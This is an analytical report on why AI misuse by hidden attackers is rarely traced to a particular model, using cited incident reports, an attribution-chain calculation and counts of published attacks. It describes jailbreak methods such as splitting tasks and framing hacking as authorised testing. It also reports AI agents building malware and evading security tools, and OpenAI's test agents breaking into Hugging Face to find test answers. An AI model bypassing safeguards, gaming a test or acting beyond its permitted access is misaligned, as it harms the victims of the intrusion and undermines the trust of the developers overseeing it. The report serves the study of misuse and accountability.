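# Why hidden misuse of AI by skilled attackers puts little market pressure on developers

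## The argument and its terms

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to general-purpose AI models, which write text and computer code on request and increasingly carry out long tasks by themselves. They also add protections against using the models for crime and violence. These protections cost money, so each company has to decide which kinds of misuse to spend it on preventing. One argument in AI safety is that this decision is skewed, because some failures embarrass the company within hours while others are never traced to it.

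Two invented cases show the contrast between visible and hidden misuse. In the first, a user finds that a chatbot will explain how to hot-wire a car, which it normally refuses to do, if he asks for a scene from a film script. He posts a screenshot with the chatbot's name at the top. By morning a few hundred thousand people have seen it and a journalist has asked the company for comment, and within the week its engineers have blocked that wording. In the second, an extortionist has been paying for the same chatbot since the spring. She uses it to choose target companies, write code for breaking into them, sort the files she steals and word her ransom notes, splitting the work into requests that each look ordinary. Some victims pay. The police files contain the notes and payment addresses but not the chatbot's name, and the company that makes it loses nothing.

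There are real cases like the extortionist's. The security company HiddenLayer summarised one that Anthropic had disclosed, in which a single person used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for nearly every stage of a data-theft campaign. The person even had it write a personalised ransom note for each victim and set the sum by what the victim could afford.

### Safeguards, jailbreaks and attribution

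A safeguard is anything a developer adds to stop harmful use of a model. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, filter what users type and what the model answers, watch accounts for patterns of abuse, and limit who may use the most capable products. These safeguards have drawbacks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research for governments, that filters take extra computing power and that some attacks still get past them. Filters also turn away honest customers. SecurityBrief UK reported that Anthropic gave its model Claude Fable 5 a wider safety margin than earlier models, which means it blocks some cybersecurity questions that may be harmless.

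A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging requests to get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Bengio and colleagues give examples such as putting the request in Morse code, asking in a language that barely appears in the training data, and splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces, each for a separate conversation. Many leading models now resist most of these tricks, but people keep finding new ones. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, so whoever has one need not start again with each request. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

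The hot-wiring screenshot shows a casual jailbreak, which someone did out of curiosity, for amusement or for publicity, and then shared. The extortionist is a determined attacker, meaning a person or group with a harmful goal, some skill, and a reason to hide both the goal and the method. These labels separate people by motive. Both kinds of people can use the same technique, and an attacker may copy a wording within hours of someone else posting it as a joke.

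Investigators usually use "attribution" to mean finding out who carried out an attack. Attribution to a model means establishing which AI model helped cause the harm, and either can succeed without the other. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes a device that the security company's analysts found inside a customer's network in May 2026, on which about a dozen AI agents were writing and testing malicious software. The analysts could tell that the agent in charge of core operations ran on Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, but they knew the human operator only by a code name they had assigned, STAC6994. Conversely, a court can convict an extortionist without anyone asking which chatbot wrote the notes. Sometimes the public learns neither the attacker's name nor the model's. A September 2026 entry under AI Incident Database's *Enterprise IT systems* concerns an organisation that reported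 a breach to Spain's data protection authority. Someone had used an AI agent to exploit flaws in an application, change personal data and access invoices. The entry identifies the agent's model only as "a known language model".

The developer holds much of the evidence about which model did what in its provider logs, which record what users asked and what the model answered. Anthropic used its own automated safeguards and investigators to find the 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Outsiders occasionally get similar records. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, analysed prompt logs that Talos, Cisco's security research arm, had collected from attackers' own machines. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run it privately, so the developer has no logs of that use.

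Developers and security firms publish threat reports that describe some of the misuse they find. Publishers acknowledge that these cases are selected. The broadcaster WDBO, for example, quoted Anthropic as saying that the cases in one report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel the company had identified.

The traced share of a kind of harm is the fraction that somebody has linked to a particular model and to a failure of its safeguards. Suppose one chatbot helped with 200 extortion cases in a year, and six of them were publicly linked to that chatbot and to a failure of its safeguards. The traced share would be 3%. The attribution gap is the harm a model helps cause that nobody has publicly linked to it, in this example the other 194 cases.

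### How a failure can cost a developer something

In this report, "market feedback" means losses or gains that reach a developer through customers, investors, insurers, courts or reputation because of how people used its model. Customers can cancel, or switch to a competitor when their contract ends. Journalists can name the company in stories about a harm, which reach people who have never used its product. Investors can sell their shares, or pay less for new ones, if they expect lost sales or fines. Insurers can raise premiums or refuse to cover AI-related claims. Courts can order the company to compensate victims.

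Developers do take these channels seriously, at least in what they disclose. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026, 93 of the 335 pages in its filing dealt with risks to shareholders (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The company warned that its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, which could lead to safety incidents, regulatory intervention or reputational harm. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing said little about the risks to everybody else. That omission is unsurprising, because securities law requires companies to disclose risks to shareholders, not risks to the public. Harm to the public becomes a cost to the developer only through channels like these.

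### The five premises

The argument then runs:

1. Serious misuse is mostly the work of determined attackers, who act in private and have reason to hide.
2. Investigators rarely link that misuse to a particular model.
3. Where nobody makes the link, the developer bears little of the cost.
4. Casual jailbreaks name the model and spread.
5. Developers spend on safeguards where they bear costs.

Conclusion: spending on safeguards tilts toward visible failures.

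The argument's core economic claim is conventional. Bengio and colleagues write that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, and they class this as an ordinary market failure. The rest of the argument consists of factual claims, any of which could turn out false.

Premise 1 would fail if much of the serious harm came from people who do not bother to hide, but developers expect otherwise. In a 2025 report on its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic assumed that anyone seeking help with such a weapon would need dozens of queries over weeks if not months, and probably a jailbreak as well, which is far more than one screenshot could show. The company also scores accounts as riskier if they use tactics that evade detection. Attackers who work in private can still operate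 on a large scale. Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published in November 2026, describes one operator who used 12 AI agents against organisations in 11 countries. Evidence against the premise comes from Sophos, which found criminal forums with channels where members swap jailbreaking techniques and prompt templates. People who hide from the police may be fairly open with one another, and security researchers read those forums.

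Premise 2 would be false if the traced share were high. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list introduced in Miessler's *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026), covers attacks in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected. By 17 November 2026 it held 289 attacks since 2023 and named the model in 119 of them. So a named model is fairly common among listed attacks. But the list includes only attacks that somebody noticed and wrote up, and tracing involves several steps before that point, beginning with discovering that the attacker used AI. Sophos believes that in many incidents AI assistance leaves no sign in the data that security products collect.

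Costs that arrive without any link to a particular developer would count against premise 3. A disaster that nobody could trace might frighten customers away from AI in general or lead to new regulation of every developer. Anthropic evidently thinks something like this is possible. Ortutay reports that it warned investors about a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI, even one that its own models did not cause. But such a cost would fall on careful and careless developers alike, and it is unclear how much it would push any one developer to strengthen its safeguards.

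Premise 4 looks the safest of the five, since a screenshot usually shows which product it came from. It would weaken if most casual jailbreaks stayed hidden, as some do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe programmes in which OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders who find jailbreaks relevant to weapons of mass destruction. Participants sign agreements that bar them from publishing, and many jailbreakers post on X instead.

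The premises also leave out a step. The conclusion follows only if the spread of a screenshot harms the developer, and security researchers at KU Leuven doubt that it does. They write that jailbreaking gets plenty of media attention, yet "Companies do not care about jailbreaking". If they are right, the argument fails even if premise 4 is true.

Premise 5 is the hardest to test, because almost any spending can be explained by some cost that the developer might fear. The obvious evidence against it is spending to counter misuse that no outsider would ever trace. Examples include Anthropic's weapons safeguards and the investigators who helped find those 832 accounts. A defender of the premise can reply that a mass-casualty attack would probably be traced, so the company is still guarding against a cost to itself. Spending that continued when the developer expected no such cost would be better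 evidence.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer a comparison that suggests the opposite. Anthropic keeps its reporting programme for weapons jailbreaks closed, but lets anyone report a cyber jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 without a confidentiality agreement. They attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than severity, because the cyber channel opened after the US government had reportedly suspended access to the model over its cyber capabilities. This fits premise 5 if government action counts as a cost, but the comparison covers only two programmes at one company.

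Some critics think the tilt runs the other way. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, complains that ever since its first safety policy Anthropic has worried too much about possible catastrophes and too little about everyday harm such as ordinary chatbot errors. Settling this would need a standard to measure the tilt against. A natural one is how a developer would divide its budget if it had to pay for all the harm its model helped cause. By that standard, a company could spend heavily on hidden misuse and still spend too little. The safeguards also overlap. A filter that stops the extortionist's request will often stop the joker's too, so a tilt can show only in safeguards that work against one and not the other.

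### Visible failures and serious failures

A failure is visible if people outside the company can see it and tell which model was involved. It is serious if it causes, or could easily cause, great harm. These properties are separate, and all four combinations occur.

The hot-wiring screenshot is a visible but minor failure, because car thieves didn't need chatbots to hot-wire cars. The alleged cyber jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was visible and, if the allegation was sound, serious. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it led the US government to shut down access within days of the launch. A teenager who talks a chatbot into writing obscene limericks and shows them to nobody has produced a hidden and minor failure.

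Hidden and serious failures are hard to illustrate, because any known example is no longer hidden. A reasonable example is the gap described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic runs filters that are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 until April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms through which outside contractors give feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Webull reported that Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, and said it had fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse. The failure was serious because of the misuse it could have allowed.

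A failure can also become more visible without becoming any worse. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used Claude Code, and it published its findings on 13 November, according to the AI Incident Database. The campaign was just as serious before publication, but no reader of the news could yet have held it against the company. Seriousness is also much harder to measure than visibility. Anyone can count the views of a screenshot, but when Anthropic proposed a scale for cyber jailbreaks, it had to start by admitting that there was no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is.

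## What it takes to link a harm to a particular model

News reports of an attack usually name the victim and sometimes the attacker. For a report to also name an AI model and count against its developer, somebody has to notice the harm, establish that the attacker used AI, identify the model, and show that one of its safeguards failed. Blaming the developer for the outcome also requires showing that the model made a difference to it. Different organisations tend to hold the evidence for different findings, and the attacker has reason to prevent all of them.

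### The arithmetic of the chain

The first four links together give the traced share. The chance of making each link depends on having made the ones before it, so the chances multiply:

traced share = P(noticed) × P(AI use established | noticed) × P(model identified | AI use established) × P(safeguard failure shown | model identified)

The vertical bar means "given that". To illustrate the arithmetic with invented numbers, suppose the four probabilities are 0.7, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Out of 1,000 harms that a model helped cause, people notice 700. They establish AI use in 210 of those, identify the model in 84, and show a failed safeguard in 42. The traced share is therefore 4.2%, and the other 958 harms make up the attribution gap.

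The product of the four probabilities is tiny, even though none of them is tiny on its own. Perfecting any one step would still leave most harms untraced. If people noticed every harm and nothing else changed, the traced share would rise only to 6%. If they instead always recognised AI use in the harms they noticed, it would rise to 14%, because that step has the lowest probability in this example.

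The invented 0.7 may also be too high. The essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Department of Justice finding that victims report only 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement. Replacing 0.7 with 0.15 lowers the traced share to 0.9%. That is probably too low, since a victim who doesn't go to the police may still hire a security firm that publishes its findings.

A single average can also mislead. Suppose careless attackers cause half of the 1,000 harms, of which 8% are traced, and careful attackers cause the other half, of which 0.4% are traced. The average is still 4.2%, but if the careful attackers do more damage per attack, less than 4.2% of the damage is traced.

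Developers can also trace harms by searching their provider logs. They start at the third link in the chain, because they already know the model and have to find out whether anyone was harmed. If developers independently exposed 5% of all harms this way, safeguard failures included, the total traced share in the example would be 1 − (0.958 × 0.95), or about 9%. So even a modest effort by developers could expose about as many harms as all outside investigations combined.

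### Six sources of knowledge and how long they may last

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* lists six sources from which defenders can learn about AI-enabled attacks. Two of them involve penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses before attackers do.

| Source | Who holds the information | What may erode it |
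|---|---|---|
| Tests of models' hacking ability | Developers, governments and testing organisations | Models soon master even the hardest tests, and real networks have live defenders |
| Defenders' own use of AI to find flaws and test systems | Security firms, AI companies and network defenders | The work will go on, but commercial interests shape what they publish |
| Free AI tools for penetration testing | Anyone who downloads them | Makers may withhold them or sell them, and better models may need fewer tools |
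| Criminal forums and marketplaces | Researchers and security firms that follow them | Criminals may move to private channels |
| Forensic study of incidents | The victim and perhaps a firm it hires | Attackers hide their methods, and models are getting better at leaving few traces |
| Provider logs | The developers | Attackers may switch to open-weight models or divide work among providers |

The first three sources measure what AI can do. A test may show that a model can break into a simulated network, but not who used it against a particular hospital. Forum discussions are closer to real crime, but they seldom concern an attack that anyone could identify, and sophisticated attackers rarely take part. The essay mentions a study by Dupont and colleagues of criminals' conversations from January to July 2025. The participants argued over which models to adopt and mostly doubted that AI was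 much use to them, though those doubts are probably out of date.

That leaves forensic study and provider logs as the only sources that regularly connect a model to a harm. The essay's author is pessimistic about both, and expects outsiders to keep a rough picture of what AI systems can do while cutting-edge attacks become harder to detect. If that forecast is right, the share of harms traced to a particular model will fall as models become more dangerous.

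The essay predicts that attackers will leave hosted models if open-weight ones become about as cost-effective, if most attacks don't need the best models, or if safeguards become too restrictive to work around. The last reason is awkward for developers because a safeguard that drove an attacker off their service would also leave them without the logs that might have exposed the attack.

### Noticing the harm

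An extortionist has to tell the victim about the theft to get paid, but a spy copying a ministry's email wants to go unnoticed and may succeed.

A victim who notices an attack may still keep quiet about it. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* notes that most attacks never become public and that many aren't investigated thoroughly enough to determine whether AI was involved. Only the victim then has the evidence, and it is lost once the victim wipes and rebuilds its machines.

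Defenders occasionally notice an attack while the attacker is still preparing it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes criminals who had planned to break into many systems at once through a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The flaw let an intruder who already had a valid password get past the second login check in a popular administration tool. Google told the maker and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began. A prevented attack has no victims to sue or complain, so a developer whose model had helped would feel less pressure than if the plan had worked.

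Investigators can also see an attack where there was none. In August 2025 the security company ESET discovered PromptLock, ransomware that ran on an AI model. According to Sophos, it was most likely an academic demonstration.

### Establishing AI use

Google had "high confidence" that the criminals used an AI model to find the zero-day and turn it into a weapon. Its evidence was the script itself, which was full of tutorial-style explanatory notes and had detailed help menus and textbook formatting. The script also included a severity score that a model had apparently made up, since no official score could have existed for a flaw that nobody had reported.

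Comments in code have revealed other attackers' use of AI. Google examined CANFAIL, malware that suspected Russian hackers used against Ukrainian organisations. The program contained large blocks of code that did nothing, presumably to distract anyone analysing it, with comments marking them as unused. Google concluded that the attackers had probably asked a model for filler code and that the model had added the comments.

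The security company Symantec found a different kind of trace when it investigated a break-in at an American retailer in September 2026. According to its report, *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* (2026), the intruders at first typed their commands by hand. They made three typing errors over 110 distinct actions, and their commands averaged about 45 characters. The next day they submitted around 50 scripts in two hours, with a median length of more than 500 characters and no typing errors. Some scripts began with comments that stated a hypothesis, cited earlier results and revised a previous conclusion, reasoning that people breaking into a server do not normally write down. In one, the writer noted that earlier results had come through an unreliable connection and needed checking from another machine.

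Software can act faster than any person, so speed can be a sign of AI use, but a monitor that looked only for superhuman speed would have missed the AI in the retailer intrusion. The intruders' scripts were always at least seven seconds apart, and Symantec thinks, with moderate confidence, that a person was copying text back and forth between the server and an AI tool.

All of this evidence depends on attackers leaving the model's characteristic patterns in place. They can tidy the code or imitate somebody else's style, and *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* warns that they could also fake the behaviour defenders look for. The evidence also comes only from AI output that reaches the victim. Sophos strongly suspects that an extortionist in a recent ransomware case used AI to write a detailed analysis of the stolen data, which the extortionist then used to pressure the victim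 during negotiations. If the extortionist had used AI only to read the files and decide how much to demand, the victim would have seen nothing unusual.

STAC6994, the operation whose dozen AI agents Sophos found inside a customer's network, better illustrates how little trace AI use can leave. The agents developed nearly 80 software modules and tested more than 70 ways of evading security products. The operator later deployed ransomware and stole data, yet Sophos found no evidence of AI embedded in the deployed malware. An investigator who had only the finished malware could easily have taken it for the work of a capable programmer.

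### Identifying the model

Google and Symantec each concluded that attackers had used AI, but neither named the model. Symantec could not identify the model or service. It noticed that comments disappeared from the scripts for several days and returned in a different style, which may mean that the intruders used more than one model. Google did not believe that the criminals had used its own model, Gemini.

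Google doesn't explain how it ruled out Gemini. It may have checked its own logs, since its researchers do compare Gemini's records with forensic evidence from attacks. They can't search OpenAI's or Anthropic's records in the same way. A developer with a forensic team can therefore clear its own model more easily than it can identify a competitor's, and it has a commercial reason to announce that its own model wasn't used. Google's statement may be correct, but outsiders can't check it.

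When investigators do name a model, they have often inspected the attacker's own equipment. Sophos calls the STAC6994 case unusual because the attacker had left the development framework on a device that its analysts could examine. If the same agents had run on a rented server elsewhere, Sophos would have had little evidence.

CrowdStrike, another security company, could also see which models four hacking groups used between May and August 2026, because all four had left the servers that ran their AI systems open to anyone on the web. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises WIRED's October report of the findings. The models were mostly versions of Anthropic's Claude, along with open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One group, which worked in Spanish and English, used Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek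 V4 Pro to compromise at least 15 organisations.

CrowdStrike could describe in this detail only groups that had made this elementary mistake. Its four cases therefore don't show how many other groups avoided it, or that attackers are generally careless and easy to trace. Two of the four groups made the mistake despite having built sophisticated systems.

Malware sometimes contains a model's name, so an investigator with a copy can establish that it uses AI and identify the model. Google's researchers found the name "gemini-2.5-flash-lite" in the code of PROMPTSPY, a program that takes control of Android phones. PROMPTSPY sends the model a description of what is on the screen, and the model replies with instructions on where to tap or swipe. Network traffic can also reveal AI use. Sophos writes that connections to AI services are among the few reliable signs of LameHug, malware that requests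 new commands from a hosted open-weight model while it runs. Malware that carried its own small model would make no such connections, although Sophos cites an assessment by the security firm Recorded Future that had found no confirmed example.

Provider logs are the clearest evidence. A log shows which account sent a request, but the person using that account may have no connection with its owner. Sophos found criminals selling access keys for Claude, ChatGPT and Grok. Google describes a more organised trade, in which intermediary services give attackers anonymous use of premium models, and automated systems keep opening new accounts. Attackers also break into companies and use the victims' own AI subscriptions. CrowdStrike's annual threat report (2026) describes one such campaign, which sent nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes. The developer would see a sudden rise in usage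 by a paying corporate customer.

Dividing the work among models also makes a harm harder to trace. If an attacker plans with one company's model and writes code with another's, each company holds only part of the record, and neither part may look like a crime. The Chinese-speaking group that CrowdStrike studied relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, reached it through an intermediary in China, and had other AI tools ready as fallbacks. The group combined several obstacles to tracing, and its activity could be linked to a particular model only because its server was open.

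When an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, investigators who cannot obtain the machine have to rely on the style of the output.

Investigators can know which model was used and still not name it publicly. In October 2026, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* identified one of the models in an espionage campaign as DeepSeek and the other only as "another commercial LLM" (large language model). CrowdStrike may have been unable to identify the second model, or it may have chosen not to name it. Either way, the report did not publicly link that model's developer to the campaign.

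### Showing that a safeguard failed

A criminal's use of a model does not prove that its safeguards failed. Much of what attackers ask for is ordinary work that safeguards are supposed to allow, such as translating a letter or fixing a bug. To show a failure, an investigator needs to know what the attacker asked, what the model answered, and whether the developer meant to prevent that answer. Forensic evidence from a victim's network seldom includes any of this.

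The best evidence again comes from cases in which somebody saw the attacker's side. CrowdStrike found that all four of its groups had bypassed the models' safeguards, often by presenting the hacking as authorised security testing. The request built into the PROMPTSPY program gives the model a harmless-sounding role, which Google interprets as an attempt to get past its safety filters. Investigators therefore had both the request and signs of intent to deceive.

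STAC6994 is less clear. Sophos describes the operator's software as a "red team" framework, which security professionals use to imitate attackers with a client's consent. A legitimate tester might want a model's help with almost all of the same tasks. So whether Claude's safeguards failed depends on what the developer knew about the user and how much risk it had decided to accept from strangers. Sophos could not learn either from the device it examined.

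Defenders face the same ambiguity. When the AI company Hugging Face suffered an intrusion in July 2026, it tried to analyse the attacker's commands with leading hosted models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker" (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026), so the company used an open-weight model instead. A safeguard that allowed Hugging Face's requests might also have allowed the same text from an attacker, and it would be hard to call that a malfunction.

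When a group uses several models, an investigator also has to work out which one did the harmful part. Bot Mutiny reports that Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told WIRED that safeguards vary in strength between models, even those from the same developer. A group can send each request to whichever model will accept it. If the decisive step ran on a private copy of an open-weight model, the user could have removed its safeguards beforehand, and there would be no failure to attribute to a hosted model that only tidied up the code.

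### Whether the model made a difference

A developer's responsibility depends on this last link, although the share of harms traced to a model does not. The usual test compares what happened with what would have happened without the model, which nobody can observe directly.

The attack on the retailer is unusually close to a before-and-after comparison. While the intruders typed by hand, security software stopped every payload they prepared, and at one point they ran the same blocked program five times in about 20 minutes. After they began submitting AI-written scripts, they went from first querying the retailer's network-monitoring software to running commands on a second server in roughly ten minutes. Symantec concluded that none of the techniques was new, but that AI let the attackers quickly find a complicated way round the obstacle and apply it reliably.

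The comparison is flawed, though, because scripts in the same AI-like style had appeared on three of the retailer's database servers on 18 September, before the hand-typed phase began. The attackers had probably been using AI already, and the difference between the two phases may partly reflect who was at the keyboard or which server they were working on. Symantec also observed no data theft or encryption. The AI seems to have changed how far the intruders got, but the final harm is unknown.

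Other evidence suggests that the models mostly added speed. Sophos estimates that STAC6994's agents cut weeks of development to days, but says the evidence did not fully support the agents' own claims of near-universal success. Meyers said that CrowdStrike's four groups used no new exploits and targeted preventable weaknesses, which other attackers could presumably have found too. But speed and volume can matter a lot when such weaknesses are common. Geller (2026), in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*, reports that the two groups with simple systems still broke into "numerous organizations". CrowdStrike concluded from this that engineering difficulty was no longer the main barrier to running such campaigns on a large scale. The models may have supplied much of the skill that attackers like these lacked.

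This still leaves open whether the particular model mattered. An attack that used Claude may differ greatly from one that used no AI, but hardly at all from one that used a rival model. CrowdStrike's evidence suggests that attackers can easily switch models, since the groups combined models from different developers and almost always used older versions instead of the most advanced ones. A developer could therefore argue that a stronger safeguard would only have sent the attackers to another model. This is partly true, but every developer with a comparable model could say the same, which would excuse all of them.

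### The Hugging Face intrusion

The intrusion at Hugging Face was an accident rather than misuse, but it is a rare chance to compare the same incident before and after somebody named the model. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had accessed a limited set of its internal datasets and several of its credentials.

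By then Hugging Face knew that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the intrusion from beginning to end. It had a log of more than 17,000 events, which it had used with AI help to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. It had also hired forensic specialists and told law enforcement. But it did not know which model powered the agents, or even whether it was a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one. The first two links were as strong as a victim could hope to make them, but the third was missing. A victim's log records what an intruder does to the victim's machines, and the agents communicate with their model somewhere else.

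The developer did not know either. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) reconstructs the events from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August. On 16 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI. Three days later it found suspicious activity in its own systems. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials found in the investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them. This was how OpenAI discovered that the intruder was its own models.

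OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the agents had run on several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. The agents had been taking a test of hacking ability and had broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Identifying the models therefore also changed the apparent motive, because no criminal had been involved.

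The fourth link has no real counterpart here. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left off the filters it uses in its public products. The company had failed to contain a test, which is different from a customer getting past a safeguard.

Public discussion changed quickly once OpenAI had come forward. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published the day before, focused on the novelty of an intrusion run entirely by AI. No model had yet been identified, so the story's only complaint about AI developers was that their safeguards were too strict and had obstructed Hugging Face's analysis. Two days later, Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reported for the German broadcaster DW on a security failure at OpenAI and included a statement from its chief executive, Sam Altman. At the end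 of August, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, was still covering what OpenAI had not disclosed.

OpenAI also took on burdens that a developer would not have faced if the intruder had stayed anonymous. It worked with CrowdStrike on the investigation and invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess how its models had behaved and publish their findings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company quarantined the model mainly responsible, delayed some of its most advanced training runs and tightened its security.

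ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), a list that the Associated Press compiled in October, includes reports by the research lab Transluce of failed hacking attempts on American and Canadian government websites. The Canadian government began a review, and OpenAI briefed Canadian officials. Transluce found the tactics in the Canadian attempts consistent with earlier activity that it had attributed to OpenAI, but it did not confidently attribute these attempts to the company. Comparing new incidents with a known example of how a developer's agents behave gives investigators another way to identify a model, though a weak one.

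Naming the model explains only part of the reaction. A company losing control of its own AI during a test is a bigger story than a criminal misusing a released product, and some of the scrutiny would surely have been milder if the story had been about misuse. When WIRED reported in October that four hacking groups had used Claude and DeepSeek, Anthropic provided no comment before publication and DeepSeek did not immediately respond.

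The accident was also easier to trace than most misuse would be. OpenAI had a small set of internal tests to search, an investigation already under way, and stolen credentials that matched the victim's. Making the connection still took four days from Hugging Face's announcement. To trace an ordinary crime, the developer would have to find the attacker among millions of customers, quite possibly without knowing there was a victim.

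## How often misuse is traced, and by whom

Nobody knows what share of harmful AI use investigators link to a model, because nobody knows how much harmful use there is. Several organisations have counted the cases they can see. The broadest count for cyberattacks is *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public list of 289 attacks that names a model in 119 of them. Miessler, who publishes a security newsletter, built it to learn how much attackers use AI and with which tools.

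### Counting published attacks

Each entry on the list is one operation that an AI developer, a security firm, a government or the press has publicly described. Miessler grades the entries by the evidence that the attacker used AI.

| Grade | Evidence required | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The developer, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attacker used AI, with evidence such as provider logs, recovered prompts or malware that calls a model | 146 |
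| Strong | A credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces such as the style of the code | 110 |
| Suspected | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or the attacker's own claim | 33 |

The grades don't measure damage or show whether a safeguard failed. An attack can also get the top grade without anyone knowing which model was used. Since 146 attacks have that grade and only 119 entries name a model, at least 27 of the confirmed attacks have no named model.

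A model's name appears in 41% of the entries. This figure estimates the chance of identifying the model once somebody has established that AI was used, and it is close to the 0.4 assumed in the worked example. At that rate, the word "rarely" in premise 2 is too strong for attacks like these.

But the premise concerns all serious misuse, including attacks that never reached the list. If the list contains one in ten of the attacks in which AI really helped, publishers have named a model in about 4% of all such attacks. If it contains one in a hundred, the share is about 0.4%. The number of unlisted attacks affects this share far more than whether the 41% should be 35% or 50%.

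The list offers a rough clue to that size. Only 57 of its attacks have two or more independent publishers, while 201 have one and the other 31 come solely from an incident database. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count species: if they have seen most species only once, they have probably missed many others. A common formula, Chao's estimator, gives a minimum for the number missed:

unseen ≥ (number seen once)² / (2 × number seen twice)

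If all 57 attacks had exactly two publishers, the estimate would be 201² / (2 × 57), or about 354 unseen attacks. The total would then be at least 643, and publishers would have named a model in at most 19% of them.

The formula works less well for attacks than for beetles. A security firm that reads about a rival's case may not publish its own account, which would make the estimate too high. A report can also prompt other firms to look for the same attackers, which would make the estimate too low. And the estimate covers only attacks that some publisher had a chance of finding, so it excludes an extortionist who left no trace of AI on the victim's network and whom no developer caught.

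Eight of the 27 entries for 2024 have ChatGPT in their labels. OpenAI itself disclosed all eight, five of them jointly with Microsoft. All eight have the top grade, compared with six of the other 19. This pattern is what one would expect if developers' own logs were the main source of model names, though the numbers are small and some entries may name a model that their labels leave out.

Another ten of the 27 entries involve cloned voices or faked video, such as a video call that fraudsters used against the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong. Such fakes generally come from specialised tools, not chatbots. Of the other 17 entries, at least eight (47%) name a model. So the 41% for the whole list may understate how often publishers name a chatbot when one was involved.

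The list doesn't break down its headline figures by damage, so they can't show whether publishers name the model more or less often when an attack is serious. Developers tend to write about their most notable cases, which probably raises the naming rate for serious attacks and would make those attacks look easier to trace than they are.

Growth in the list is equally hard to interpret. The list has five attacks from 2023, 27 from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026 up to mid-November. The AI carried out attack work itself in 13 of the 2025 attacks and 79 of the 2026 attacks. Attackers have surely used AI agents more, but developers and security firms have also looked harder and published more.

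Investigators sometimes identify the attacker's software but not the model behind it. Miessler keeps a companion index of 154 open-source programs that direct AI agents in hacking, and 26 groups have used 14 of them in real attacks. Many such programs work with models from several developers, so finding one on a server doesn't show whose model it was using.

### What one developer saw

Anthropic's study *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives some idea of how much misuse never reaches a list like Miessler's. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse over one year. These are only some of the accounts Anthropic investigated and banned in that time, chosen because they had enough detail to classify under MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Even this subset is nearly three times as large as Miessler's count for all developers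 over almost four years.

The number of accounts doesn't show how many attacks there were, because one group may use many accounts and some of the people behind them may never have broken into anything. The most common activity was preparation. Claude was used to develop malware on 560 of the 832 accounts, but for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network) on only 54.

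The researchers scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding three parts:

risk score = threat (0–35) + vulnerability (0–35) + impact (0–30)

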